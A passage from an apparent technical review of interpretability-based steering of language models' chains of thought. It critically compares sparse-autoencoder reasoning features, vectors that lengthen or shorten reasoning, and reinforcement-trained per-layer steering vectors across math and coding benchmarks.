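The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalizes feature activations, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose x = (3, 0.4), λ = 1, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The activations f = (3, 0.4) reproduce x exactly and give a loss of 3.4. Setting the second activation to zero lowers the loss to 0.4² + 3 = 3.16. The penalty therefore removes small components, and only a few features remain active at each token.

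In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on activations from the 19th layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on chains of thought from its larger reasoning model, R1. They trained it on a billion tokens, half ordinary chat and half R1's reasoning. The SAE has 65,536 features, and the activations have 4,096 dimensions. About 85 features are active at a typical token, and together they account for 84% of the variance in the activations.

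### Choosing features by the words around them

To find the features tied to reasoning, Galichin and colleagues started from words. They compared R1's reasoning with ordinary written solutions to the same problems and chose ten expressions that R1 uses much more often: "alternatively", "hmm", "maybe", "wait", "perhaps", "let me", "therefore", "however", "but" and "another". They then gave each feature a score:

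ReasonScoreᵢ = Rᵢ × Hᵢ^0.7 − Oᵢ

Rᵢ is feature i's share of all feature activation from two tokens before these words to three tokens after them. Oᵢ is its share everywhere else. Hᵢ measures, from 0 to 1, how evenly the feature's activation is spread over the ten expressions.

Suppose a feature supplies 0.5% of the activation near the ten expressions and 0.1% elsewhere. If it responds equally to all ten, H = 1 and its score is 0.4%. If it responds equally to only two, H is about 0.30 and the score falls to 0.12%. If it responds to "wait" alone, H = 0 and the score is −0.1%. The formula therefore excludes features that respond to a single word, but a feature can still rank high by responding to all ten.

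Galichin and colleagues examined the 200 highest-scoring features by hand and kept 46 that seemed to track uncertainty, exploration of alternatives or reflection on earlier steps. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, also start from reasoning vocabulary, but look for features that make such words more likely to be the next token.

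While the model generates its answer, Galichin and colleagues amplify one feature:

x ← x + γ fᵢᵐᵃˣ dᵢ

Here fᵢᵐᵃˣ is the feature's highest activation on a sample of reasoning text. They set γ to 2 after trying values from 1 to 8 on MATH-500. If a feature's activation never exceeds 5 on the sample, steering adds 10 times its direction.

### Accuracy and answer length in the distilled model

Without steering, the model scored 53.3% on AIME 2024, 93.2% on MATH-500 and 50.0% on GPQA Diamond, and its reasoning averaged 12,400, 3,900 and 7,900 tokens respectively. The table shows how amplifying each feature changed accuracy, in percentage points, with the change in reasoning length in brackets.

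| Amplified feature | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3942 | +3.4 (−10%) | −0.2 (−13%) | −3.5 (−15%) |
| 4395 | +3.4 (+19%) | +2.2 (+5%) | +2.0 (+8%) |
| 16441 | +6.7 (+13%) | +1.8 (+5%) | +4.0 (+5%) |
| 16778 | +3.4 (+14%) | +0.8 (+21%) | +1.0 (+14%) |
| 25953 | +6.7 (+3%) | +1.0 (+8%) | +3.0 (+3%) |
| 46691 | +3.4 (+13%) | +1.0 (+8%) | +4.0 (+1%) |
| 61104 | +13.4 (−3%) | +1.8 (−8%) | +3.0 (−5%) |

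The paper's abstract reports a 2.2-point gain in accuracy and 20.5% longer reasoning, but these figures come from different features. Feature 4395 gave the largest gain on MATH-500 and made the reasoning only 5% longer. Feature 16778 made it 20.5% longer and gained 0.8 points. The largest gain in the table, 13.4 points on AIME, came from feature 61104, which shortened the reasoning on all three benchmarks, so longer reasoning doesn't explain that gain.

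The gains are small when counted in questions. Steering with feature 61104 raised the number of AIME problems solved from 16 to 20 out of 30. Steering with feature 4395 solved 11 more of the 500 MATH problems, and the best GPQA result was a gain of 8 out of 198 questions, about one standard error.

The MATH-500 gains are also subject to selection bias. Galichin and colleagues first steered with each of the 46 features on MATH-500. Nine raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 changed it little or lowered it by up to 2 points, and 8 lowered it by up to 4. They kept those nine and feature 3942, which shortened the answers, and the table covers seven of these ten. If steering had no effect and scores varied by about one point from run to run, around 14 of the 46 features would pass the half-point threshold by chance.

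AIME and GPQA were not used to choose the features, so these benchmarks are a better test. Six of the seven features raised the score on both, by an average of about 6 points (two problems) on AIME and 3 points on GPQA. But every feature is compared with the same unsteered run. If that run scored low by chance, all the features look better than they are.

It is also unclear what the unsteered scores measure. The paper describes every score, steered or unsteered, as a majority vote over four answers. In an extended version of the paper, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025) report the same unsteered scores and lengths for another experiment, but label them single-answer accuracy. One of the labels is probably wrong. If the unsteered scores are for single answers, voting could explain part of the gain attributed to steering.

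Galichin and colleagues also tested whether the ten expressions matter for performance. When they prevented the model from writing any of them while it reasoned, accuracy fell from 53.3% to 20.0% on AIME, from 93.2% to 86.6% on MATH-500 and from 50.0% to 41.9% on GPQA, and the reasoning became 27–36% shorter. Banning the same number of random words, averaged over ten draws, gave 48.6%, 89.4% and 48.5% on the same three benchmarks. The expressions therefore seem to help the model, perhaps because it usually uses them to start a check or a new attempt. If so, a feature could raise accuracy merely by making these words more likely.

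### Features from verbal and symbolic working

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, selected features by comparing two styles of worked solution instead of using a word list. They had GPT-4.1 write two versions of the solution to each of 100 mathematics problems from MathOAI, one that describes the steps in words ("simplify each term with the same base") and one that contains only the calculations. For each feature, they averaged the activation over each version and took the absolute difference. Features for commas and sentence breaks are about equally active in both versions, so the subtraction removes them. The features with the largest differences are the candidates for steering.

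They steered three models on four sets of mathematics questions. The table shows accuracy in percent without and with steering.

| Model | GSM8K (300 questions) | MATH, levels 3 and 4 | MMLU high-school mathematics | MathOAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.3 → 62.7 | 21.5 → 21.5 | 24.8 → 27.0 | 30.2 → 32.8 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama 8B | 82.7 → 85.7 | 78.1 → 79.8 | 73.0 → 76.3 | 78.6 → 83.4 |
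| Gemma-2-9B | 88.0 → 90.7 | 51.1 → 50.6 | 51.1 → 52.2 | 60.2 → 62.6 |

The distilled model, a thinking model, gained the most, with gains of 3.3 points on high-school mathematics and 4.8 on MathOAI. On the harder MATH problems it gained 1.7 points, while Llama didn't change and Gemma lost 0.4. The average gain over all twelve comparisons was 2.1 points.

The 3.3-point gain is 9 questions out of 270, only slightly more than one standard error. The gain on MathOAI is 24 questions out of 500, which is less likely to be noise. However, Li, Wang and colleagues used a 300-question sample of GSM8K to speed up their search for the best features and strengths, and they report their GSM8K scores on the same sample. Their plots for GSM8K and MathOAI show accuracy rising and then falling as strength increases, so picking the best strength from these plots favors steering.

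Some of the starting scores are also surprisingly low. Llama scored 24.8% on four-option questions, which is chance level, and its 60.3% on GSM8K is about 20 points below the chain-of-thought scores that He and colleagues and Dutta and colleagues got from Llama-3.1-8B. One likely cause is the repetition penalty of 1.2 that Li, Wang and colleagues applied during generation. The penalty makes tokens that have already appeared less likely, which hurts in mathematics because solutions have to repeat numbers. Some of the benefit of steering may therefore come from offsetting a problem that these settings caused.

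They report that steering made answers longer, based on the quarter of questions with the shortest unsteered answers. This comparison exaggerates the effect, because an answer that is unusually short by chance will tend to be longer on a second attempt even without steering.

Li, Wang and colleagues also built a vector without an SAE, directly from the model's activations on the verbal and symbolic versions. On the distilled model, this vector matched the SAE feature on GSM8K (85.7%) and almost matched it on MathOAI (83.0% against 83.4%). It scored higher on the MATH problems (82.8% against 79.8%) and on high-school mathematics (78.2% against 76.3%). In these experiments, using an SAE showed no benefit over using the activations directly.

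### One feature or one word on Gemma 2

COMPASS seemed to work by making the model open its answer with "To", but its experiments didn't include a test of whether the word would be enough without steering. Xie ran a similar test on the base versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, for both an SAE feature and a difference-of-means vector.

Xie weakens the steering as the answer grows. With a starting strength of 400 and one of the better decay settings, the strength is 400 at the first generated token, 119 at the second, 50 at the third and about 3 at the ninth, so nearly all of the steering is applied to the first few words. The difference-of-means vector consistently made the 2B model begin with "If" and the 9B model begin with "First". The SAE feature tended to make the 2B model begin with "Since".

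The table compares steering with adding the matching word to the start of the answer. The scores are percentages, and they are lenient because an answer counts as correct if the right number appears anywhere in the output.

| Condition | 2B, GSM8K | 9B, GSM8K | 9B, SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.8 | 22.4 | 64.7 |
| Difference of means | 13.0 | 58.7 | 56.0 |
| Word "If" (2B) or "First" (9B) | 16.4 | 58.2 | 57.4 |
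| SAE feature | 18.9 | 52.2 | 70.8 |
| Word "Since" (2B) or "to" (9B) | 18.4 | 51.6 | 68.3 |
| Eight worked examples with chain of thought | 27.3 | 69.7 | 80.6 |

On GSM8K, the SAE feature beat its matching word by 6 questions out of 1,319 on the 2B model and by 8 on the 9B model, both within sampling error. The 9B feature's scores of 52.2% and 70.8% are the best from Xie's search over decay rates, whereas adding a word needs no such search. On the 2B model, the word "If" beat the difference-of-means vector by more than 3 points.

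The results on SVAMP support the same explanation. On the 9B model, the difference-of-means vector lowered accuracy by almost 9 points, and the word "First" lowered it by 7. If the vector did not work through the opening word, there would be little reason for both to help on one benchmark and hurt on another.

SAE features don't always beat the difference of means. The SAE feature did better on the 2B model and on SVAMP, but the difference of means scored 6.5 points higher on GSM8K with the 9B model. Both methods scored well below the prompt with eight worked examples, though the SAE feature closed about 60% of the gap between the plain question and that prompt on each model.

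The features' labels gave little guidance. The best feature in the 9B model is labeled as technical terms for scientific algorithms. Another feature, more active on prompts with worked examples, has a label about automotive diagnostics, and steering with it worked less well. Xie concludes that a suitable opening word may already bring out the ability that steering was meant to reach.

### Whether the features represent reasoning

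Ma, Liang and colleagues question whether SAE "reasoning features" represent reasoning in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (ICML 2026). They give a theoretical reason to expect SAEs to find the words that accompany reasoning before the reasoning itself.

They model an activation during reasoning as

h = a v₁ + b g

Here v₁ is a single direction for a recurring cue, such as the word "wait", and g, which represents the different ways of expressing the same reasoning, is random variation spread evenly over many other directions. If the dictionary contains exactly these directions, the SAE penalty shrinks every component by λ/2 and sets those smaller than λ/2 to zero.

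Suppose a = 3, b = 3, λ = 1, and g is spread over 100 directions. The threshold is 0.5, so the cue keeps an activation of 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. The other part of h has about the same total length, but each of its components is typically only 0.3, so most become zero. Ma and colleagues' theorem implies that at most 12% of this part's squared length survives, and the share shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows. The result assumes that reasoning is spread thinly over many directions. If reasoning had a strong direction, an SAE would keep it as easily as the cue. Ma and colleagues present the theory as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of how SAEs train.

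They drew up to 1,000 texts each from collections of reasoning and of ordinary web text, and cut them into 64-token pieces. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning collection, they kept the 100 features whose activation differed most between the two kinds of text, as measured by Cohen's d. Cohen's d is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each feature, such as three single words, into ordinary text. If a feature's average activation rises from 2 to 6 and the standard deviation is 5, then d = 0.8, which they count as a large effect.

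Between 45% and 90% of the features responded to the inserted tokens, depending on the combination. This range counts effects as small as d = 0.2, and Ma and colleagues took the strongest result from several ways of inserting the tokens, which favors finding an effect. In the 14 combinations they report in most detail, between 23% and 66% of the features showed a large effect. In the mathematical reasoning test of the distilled Llama with the SAE from Galichin and colleagues, 46 of 100 features showed a large effect, 31 a medium or small one, and 23 none.

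Ma and colleagues next examined 248 of the features that hadn't responded to inserted words. Google's Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each feature detects, then tried to show that it wasn't reasoning. It wrote non-reasoning texts that should activate the feature and reworded real reasoning so that it shouldn't. A non-reasoning text counted if it reached 50% of the feature's highest activation on reasoning, and a rewording counted if it stayed below 5%. After up to ten rounds, none of the 248 passed as a reasoning feature. Many responded to openers such as "Let's break down" or to formal textbook phrasing such as "We are given".

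The rewordings are the strongest evidence in the paper, because a feature for reasoning should stay active when the same argument is reworded. The inserted words are weaker evidence, because "therefore" may lead a model to treat the text as an argument, and a feature for reasoning could respond to that too. The standard is also very demanding, since a few exceptions found in ten rounds of deliberate searching count against a feature. Ma and colleagues call their definition intentionally strict, limit their conclusion to single features chosen by contrast, and say that information about reasoning could be spread over many features.

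Galichin and colleagues have some evidence that their 46 features do more than detect the ten expressions. They trained an SAE on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, first with ordinary text and then with R1's reasoning text, which is full of those expressions. Only 4% of the 46 features had a close match in that SAE. When the activations also came from the thinking model, 51% or 60% did, depending on the order of training. If the features simply detected the expressions, more of them should have appeared in the base model's SAE. However, Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning can rotate a feature's direction, which could hide some matches. Ma and colleagues also chose their features by a different criterion, so they may not have tested the same 46.

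### The steering run in the critique

Ma and colleagues steered Gemma-3-12B with its three top-ranked features, one at a time, each at γ = 2. None raised accuracy on the 30 AIME problems. Two cut the GPQA score sharply from 37.9%, one of them to 13.6%. The third lowered it to 33.3%, a drop within sampling error.

The GPQA score of 13.6% is well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the steered model was probably failing to give usable answers. That suggests the steering was too strong for this feature. Galichin and colleagues had tuned the strength and screened 46 features, whereas Ma and colleagues tried one strength and three features. Even if the screening results on the distilled Llama were accurate, three features picked at random from those 46 would miss all nine helpful ones about half the time, so the run doesn't refute the earlier gains.

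Ma and colleagues argue that steering accuracy is a poor test of what a feature represents, because simple changes to a model's wording can raise the same scores. A feature that only promotes the word "wait" could improve accuracy, and a feature that does represent reasoning could lower it if amplified too far. This weakens Galichin and colleagues' claim that their gains confirm what the features mean, but it doesn't affect the gains themselves. Galichin and colleagues compare their steered model only with the unsteered one. To learn whether the gains require steering, they would have to compare each feature with the words it promotes, as Xie did on Gemma 2.

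## Vectors that lengthen, shorten or reshape chains of thought

Thinking models write long chains of thought in which they check results, express doubt and try other approaches. Researchers amplify SAE features linked to words such as "wait", and they also steer the length or style of reasoning directly. Some try to make base models reason longer, some change how often a thinking model backtracks, and others shorten a thinking model's reasoning.

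The best-documented benefit is lower token use. Vectors that shorten reasoning cut the number of tokens by between an eighth and two-thirds on school mathematics, often with little change in accuracy. But on competition problems, one such vector lowered the accuracy of four models by between 3 and 7 percentage points.

### Making a base model reason longer

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Control for Efficiently Eliciting Long Chain-of-thought Ability of Language Models*, amplified about 150 neurons in base models. To find them, they collected answers to MATH training problems from an instruction-tuned Qwen model and a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning. They kept 160 problems with one long, reflective, correct answer and one short, unreflective, wrong answer, and looked for the neurons whose activations differed most between the two. More than half of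 these neurons were in the last layer, so the method, like COMPASS, acts mostly on the choice of next token.

In the base model, the most strongly linked neuron stays near zero for most of an answer, jumps after "wait" and then fades. The method imitates this pattern:

A ← A(1 + α f(t)), with f(t) = a − b log(t + c)

Here A is a neuron's activation, t is the number of tokens since "wait", and α sets the strength. For Qwen2.5-7B, the fitted values are a = 0.17, b = 0.033 and c = −0.997, so f falls from 0.36 at the first token to 0.10 at the tenth and 0.02 at the hundredth. With α = 4, an activation of 2 rises to 4.9, 2.8 and 2.1 at those positions.

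Base models seldom write "wait" on their own, so the method inserts it at the start of a sentence whenever the previous sentence contains at least five digits. It then does not intervene in the next four sentences.

The table shows the inserted word and the change in activations separately. "Constant" means the same neurons get a fixed amplification at every token. Scores are percentages. AMC23 is a mathematics contest, with 40 problems in this version.

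| Base model | Benchmark | Unsteered | "Wait" only | Constant only | "Wait" and constant | "Wait" and decaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | MATH-500 | 30.8 | 30.0 | 28.6 | 29.2 | 31.2 |
| | AMC23 | 12.5 | 10.0 | 7.5 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| | GPQA | 26.8 | 26.8 | 28.3 | 26.8 | 30.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 69.2 | 66.0 | 69.2 | 66.4 | 72.0 |
| | AMC23 | 45.0 | 40.0 | 45.0 | 47.5 | 57.5 |
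| | GPQA | 30.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 31.3 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 68.0 | 64.0 | 64.2 | 62.6 | 76.0 |
| | AMC23 | 65.0 | 57.5 | 45.0 | 47.5 | 65.0 |
| | GPQA | 33.8 | 32.8 | 33.3 | 34.3 | 37.9 |

Inserting "wait" alone raised the share of Qwen2.5-7B's MATH-500 answers with reflective phrases from 10% to 48% but lowered accuracy by 3.2 points. The full method raised the share to 49% and accuracy by 2.8 points, so reflective wording doesn't explain the gain. Constant amplification didn't improve MATH-500 accuracy for any of the three models, with or without the inserted word, so the gain depends on the decaying schedule.

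The 8-point gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 is 40 questions, which is hard to attribute to chance. The other gains on MATH-500 are 14 and 2 questions, and the largest gain on AMC23 is 5 problems. Zhao and colleagues also plotted accuracy against amplification strength on the MATH test set. If they used those plots to choose their settings, the reported gains are somewhat too high. The table doesn't include comparisons with randomly chosen neurons, worked examples or a written instruction to check the answer, so it doesn't show that a prompt couldn't have elicited the same ability.

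The steered answers are also still short. Steering raised the average length of Qwen2.5-7B's answers on MATH-500 from 328 tokens to 369, whereas DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model of the same size writes more than 3,000. Fine-tuning lengthens reasoning far more. After training on 817 worked solutions, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged about 3,600 tokens on these problems and got 91.6% right.

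### Changing how often a model backtracks or voices doubt

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, built a separate vector for each of several reasoning behaviors. They first compared five of DeepSeek's distilled models with five ordinary models on 100 tasks. The distilled models averaged 27.6 sentences per answer, and the ordinary models averaged 14.4. The distilled models also used a larger share of their sentences for backtracking (abandoning one approach for another), expressing uncertainty and testing examples.

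To build the vectors, they used 500 tasks from ten categories, ranging from mathematical logic to lateral thinking, and had GPT-4o label the behaviors in each chain of thought. The vector for a behavior is the average activation over the passages with that label, including the token just before each passage, minus the average over the whole dataset. They rescaled every vector to the length of a typical activation. They then used gradients to estimate how much adding the vector at each layer would change the next-token predictions, and chose the layer with the largest estimated effect, excluding early layers that mostly represent individual words.

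They then steered three distilled models, with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on 50 new tasks. Adding a vector generally raised the share of tokens that showed the behavior, and subtracting it lowered the share. This is good evidence of control over reasoning style, but the experiment did not measure whether the answers were right. The 1,000-token limit would also have cut off longer chains before they reached an answer. GPT-4o labelled the text both for building the vectors and for measuring their effect, so a vector that merely promoted wording such as "wait" could have scored well.

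*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) presents a vector for removing doubt from the reasoning of Qwen3 models. Subtracting the vector adds doubt. At low strength, subtracting it from Qwen3-1.7B's activations raised the number of paragraphs that open with doubt from 28.7 to 53.2 per answer and made answers 35% longer. Accuracy changed by −0.6 points (95% interval −3.5 to +2.3). At four times that strength, more than half of the answers hit the token limit, and accuracy fell by 5 points.

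Other ways of changing a model's strategy may do better. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* reports a 7-point gain from redirecting models away from wrong reasoning paths.

### Why longer reasoning can lower accuracy

A longer chain of thought gives a model more chances to correct a mistake, but also to abandon a right answer or get stuck in a loop. Benchmarks usually count an answer as wrong if the model reaches the token limit before finishing.

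Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, examined this problem in a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They used keywords to sort the paragraphs of its MATH-500 answers into three types. "Execution" paragraphs carry out the solution, "reflection" paragraphs check it ("Wait", "verify"), and "transition" paragraphs try a different approach ("Alternatively"). Among problems of the same difficulty level, wrong answers contained more paragraphs of all three types than correct ones. The researchers attribute most of the increase to reflection and transition, because each check or change of approach usually leads to several more execution steps.

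This correlation doesn't prove that the extra checking caused the errors. Problems within one difficulty level still vary in difficulty, and a model that can't solve a problem will probably keep checking and changing approach.

Vitenko more directly tested the effect of checking by forcing Qwen3-1.7B to answer before and after each episode of doubt in 1,000 solutions. The answer went from wrong to right in 1.8% of episodes. It was already right before 42.6% of episodes and stayed right in 97% of those, so it went from right to wrong in about 1.3% of all episodes. On balance, the checks helped slightly, but most did not affect whether the answer was right.

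Stopping early is still risky. In another test, Vitenko stopped the model's reasoning once four forced answers in a row agreed. Returning that answer scored 13.7 points lower than letting the model finish, so reasoning that looks redundant is often needed.

### SEAL and the effect of greedy decoding

SEAL's steering vector pushes a model towards execution:

S = (average activation after execution paragraphs) − (average activation after reflection and transition paragraphs)

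Chen and colleagues compute S from 1,000 MATH training problems and add it at each paragraph break, so the model is more likely to continue the solution than to check it. The same vector also works on GSM8K and programming problems. Steering to weaken execution instead cut a 7-billion-parameter model's MATH-500 score from 85.8% to 65.0%.

The main result is a gain of 11 points on MATH-500 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, using greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. An appendix reports the same experiment with ordinary random sampling, averaged over three runs. The table compares scores from the two decoding methods, in percent. "Word penalty" makes words such as "wait" and "alternatively" less likely without steering. LiveCodeBench is a set of 400 Python problems.

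| Model | Benchmark | Greedy: unsteered | Greedy: word penalty | Greedy: SEAL | Sampling: unsteered | Sampling: word penalty | Sampling: SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | MATH-500 | 67.0 | 76.6 | 78.0 | 79.9 | 80.3 | 81.6 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | MATH-500 | 85.8 | 87.4 | 89.4 | 89.7 | 90.3 | 91.3 |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | LiveCodeBench | 18.5 | 25.8 | 28.5 | 29.6 | 28.2 | 32.2 |
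| Distilled Qwen 7B | LiveCodeBench | 44.5 | 46.3 | 51.7 | 49.7 | 53.8 | 56.3 |

Sampling without steering beat SEAL with greedy decoding in three of the four rows. With sampling, the 11-point gain shrinks to 1.7 points, which is within the margin of error. Most of the original gain therefore probably came from helping the model escape loops that sampling already avoids, so it isn't evidence of hidden ability.

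The gains on programming problems hold up better. With sampling, SEAL added 6.6 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, or about 26 problems, and the word penalty added 4.1. On QwQ-32B, a thinking model from Alibaba, SEAL added 6.6 points and the penalty added 5.3. Some excess checking seems to hurt these models, but penalizing a few words fixes much of the problem.

SEAL's more consistent benefit is shorter answers. With sampling, it saved 26% of tokens on MATH-500 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 19% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 13% for QwQ-32B. The word penalty saved 20%, 15% and 14%, respectively.

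### Compression vectors and manifold steering

Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram aim only for brevity in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025; Findings of ACL 2026). For 50 problems, they pair the model's own wordy solution with a terse, equation-heavy one from GPT-4o. They average the difference between the activations at the end of the two solutions and add the resulting vector at every token the model generates. A vector from GSM8K pairs shortened MATH-500 answers almost as much as one from MATH-500 itself, so the direction for brevity appears to be similar in both datasets.

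They choose the steering strength γ by limiting how far steering may shift the next-token probabilities. They measure the shift by the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For small γ, the limit works out as

KL ≤ γ²a²/4, so γ = 2√ε/a

Here ε is the largest shift allowed, and a is the rate at which the model's next-token scores change as γ grows. If ε = 0.001, as in the paper, and a = 0.2, γ is about 0.32. The full formula adds a correction that lowers γ when the scores change nonlinearly. The limit applies to each token separately, so over 4,000 tokens, shifts of 0.001 can add up to 4, enough to change the whole chain of thought.

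The vector saved between 34% and 67% of tokens, depending on the model and benchmark, and accuracy never changed by more than 0.4 points. The test questions may not be fully held out, since the 50 problems came from the benchmarks. Azizi and colleagues also report that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered MATH-500 questions 2.73 times as fast. That is hard to reconcile with their token counts, which fell only from 3,554 to 2,353. If each token took the same time, that reduction would make answers about 1.5 times as fast.

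*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025) used only one example, with a long and a short chain of thought, to build a vector that could shorten or lengthen reasoning. It reports that steering maintained accuracy in both directions.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Manifold Steering*, also find a single direction that captures a model's tendency to overthink. A direction estimated from a limited number of examples contains noise, which can damage other abilities, so they project it onto a low-dimensional subspace in which the model's reasoning activations mostly lie. If the noise were spread evenly over 4,000 dimensions and the subspace had 40, the projection would remove about 99% of the noise's squared length. It would keep the useful part of the direction if that part lies in the subspace.

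### VERS and the comparison with a request to be brief

Vitenko builds the VERS vector with a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models that turn an activation into a written description and turn the description back into an activation. In one solution to a contest problem, Vitenko found 35 points where Qwen3-1.7B was about to voice doubt. The description at each point ended with a prediction of what the model would write next, and Vitenko replaced this with a prediction that the derivation would continue. Rebuilding the activation from both texts and averaging the differences gives a vector N of length 1. During generation, the method adds it at paragraph breaks after the first 256 tokens:

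h ← h + α‖h‖N

The factor ‖h‖ scales the added vector in proportion to the activation's length, so at α = 1 the two are equally long.

Both studies include a prompt that asks for brevity. Azizi and colleagues used Chain of Draft, which tells the model to limit each step to five words, and Vitenko added a request to solve problems concisely and avoid repetition. The table shows tokens saved and the change in accuracy in percentage points, both relative to the same model without steering or a brevity prompt. "Compression" is the vector from Azizi and colleagues.

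| Vector | Model | Benchmark | Tokens saved by steering | Accuracy change | Tokens saved by prompt | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | Distilled Qwen 7B | GSM8K | 50% | 0.0 | 49% | −0.7 |
| | | MATH-500 | 61% | +0.2 | 54% | −0.6 |
| | Distilled Llama 8B | GSM8K | 67% | +0.2 | 65% | 0.0 |
| | | MATH-500 | 34% | 0.0 | 15% | −0.4 |
| | QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 46% | −0.1 | 27% | −0.3 |
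| | | MATH-500 | 51% | +0.4 | 25% | 0.0 |
| VERS | Qwen3-1.7B | GSM8K | 46% | −0.8 | 35% | −0.1 |
| | | MATH-500 | 31% | −3.1 | 24% | −1.8 |

Steering saved more tokens than the prompt in every row, but only slightly more on GSM8K for the two distilled models. VERS also lost more accuracy than the prompt. On the 322 GSM8K questions that were hardest for Qwen3-1.7B, the prompt raised accuracy by 2.6 points, while VERS left it almost unchanged.

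In the compression study, telling the model its token limit in the prompt did much less, saving 3% to 4% on MATH-500 and 12% to 17% on GSM8K.

Vitenko also ran several methods on the same 400 MATH questions, of which unsteered Qwen3-1.7B answers 91.4% correctly. DEER, an early-exit method, prompts the model for a trial answer at each "Wait" and stops the reasoning once the model is confident enough.

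| Method | Tokens saved | Accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DEER | 37.6% | −2.9 |
| VERS | 32.2% | −3.1 |
| Ban on words that open doubt, everywhere | 30.5% | −5.1 |
| VERS at half strength | 29.8% | −1.6 |
| Ban on those words, only where VERS steers | 24.8% | −2.6 |
| SEAL, tuned for this model | 18.6% | −1.8 |

All the methods lowered accuracy, including SEAL, whose developers had reported gains on other models. Half-strength VERS has the best balance in the table, with almost the same saving as full-strength VERS and about half the accuracy loss. Vitenko didn't rerun manifold steering and used SEAL to represent that family of methods. The compression study didn't rerun SEAL either. Its SEAL scores are identical to the greedy-decoding scores in the original SEAL paper, although its other results use sampling.

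Banning doubt words also shows how hard it is to measure doubt. In one example, the model went on checking its work in Chinese.

Fine-tuning can keep solutions short after steering is removed. When Vitenko trained Qwen3-8B on its own steered solutions, the model generated 33% fewer tokens without steering and scored 0.9 points lower on 1,000 MATH questions. Training it on its shortest unsteered solutions barely reduced the token count.

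### Losses on hard problems

VERS loses more accuracy as problems get harder. On MATH-500, accuracy did not change at the easiest of the five difficulty levels and fell by 8.2 points at the hardest. On 128 competition problems, VERS lowered accuracy at all four model sizes, by 7.0 points with 1.7 billion parameters, 3.2 with 8 billion, 5.4 with 30 billion and 5.6 with 235 billion, and saved only 11% to 23% of tokens. SEAL lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on the smallest model and saved less than 4% of tokens.

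The likely reason is that a fixed vector suppresses useful checks along with useless ones. *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) argues that steering a model away from overthinking, without a target to stop at, can make it think too little. *Efficient Reasoning with Balanced Thinking* therefore varies the strength and direction of steering with the model's confidence, to reduce repetition when the model overthinks and encourage exploration when it is overconfident.

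Vitenko tried two ways to keep the useful checks while steering. The first used a probe on Qwen3-1.7B's activations, which could predict at a paragraph break whether a check that would correct the answer was about to start, with a score of 0.84 (chance is 0.5). But switching off steering whenever the probe predicted a useful check saved fewer tokens than switching it off equally often at random (20% against 30%) and preserved no more accuracy. The second, building the vector only from useless checks, didn't help either, because the result was almost identical to the vector built from useful ones.

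## Steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning

Researchers can also train a steering vector directly to make a model answer correctly. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers to each question, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. This normally changes all of the model's weights. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, froze the weights and trained one vector per layer. The vectors recovered at least about 80% of the gain from full training on mathematics. A follow-up study traced part of that gain to the first word of the answer.

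### One vector per layer

The method adds a trained vector v to the residual stream h after every layer ℓ, at every token position:

h ← h + v_ℓ

Each vector starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, so one vector per layer gives 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 trainable parameters, or about 0.0016% of the model's 8 billion weights.

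For each question x, the model samples N answers, and each answer yᵢ earns a reward rᵢ. If b is the average reward for that question, training follows the gradient

Σ (rᵢ − b) ∇ log p(yᵢ | x)

Here p(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the steered model gives to answer yᵢ. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and 4 of 16 answers are correct. Then b = 0.25, so each correct answer has a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all 16 are wrong, every weight is zero and the question has no effect on training.

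Training therefore works only if the frozen model sometimes answers correctly. The base model Qwen2.5-1.5B got only 0.63% of its sampled GSM8K answers right. If that chance were the same for every question, sampling 64 answers per question would still give at least one correct answer for about a third of the questions (1 − 0.9937⁶⁴ ≈ 33%).

### Results beside full fine-tuning and LoRA

Sinii and colleagues compared the vectors with full fine-tuning and with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small update to some of the weights. Their LoRA changes the output of each layer's MLP, the part that processes every token separately:

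h ← h + BAm

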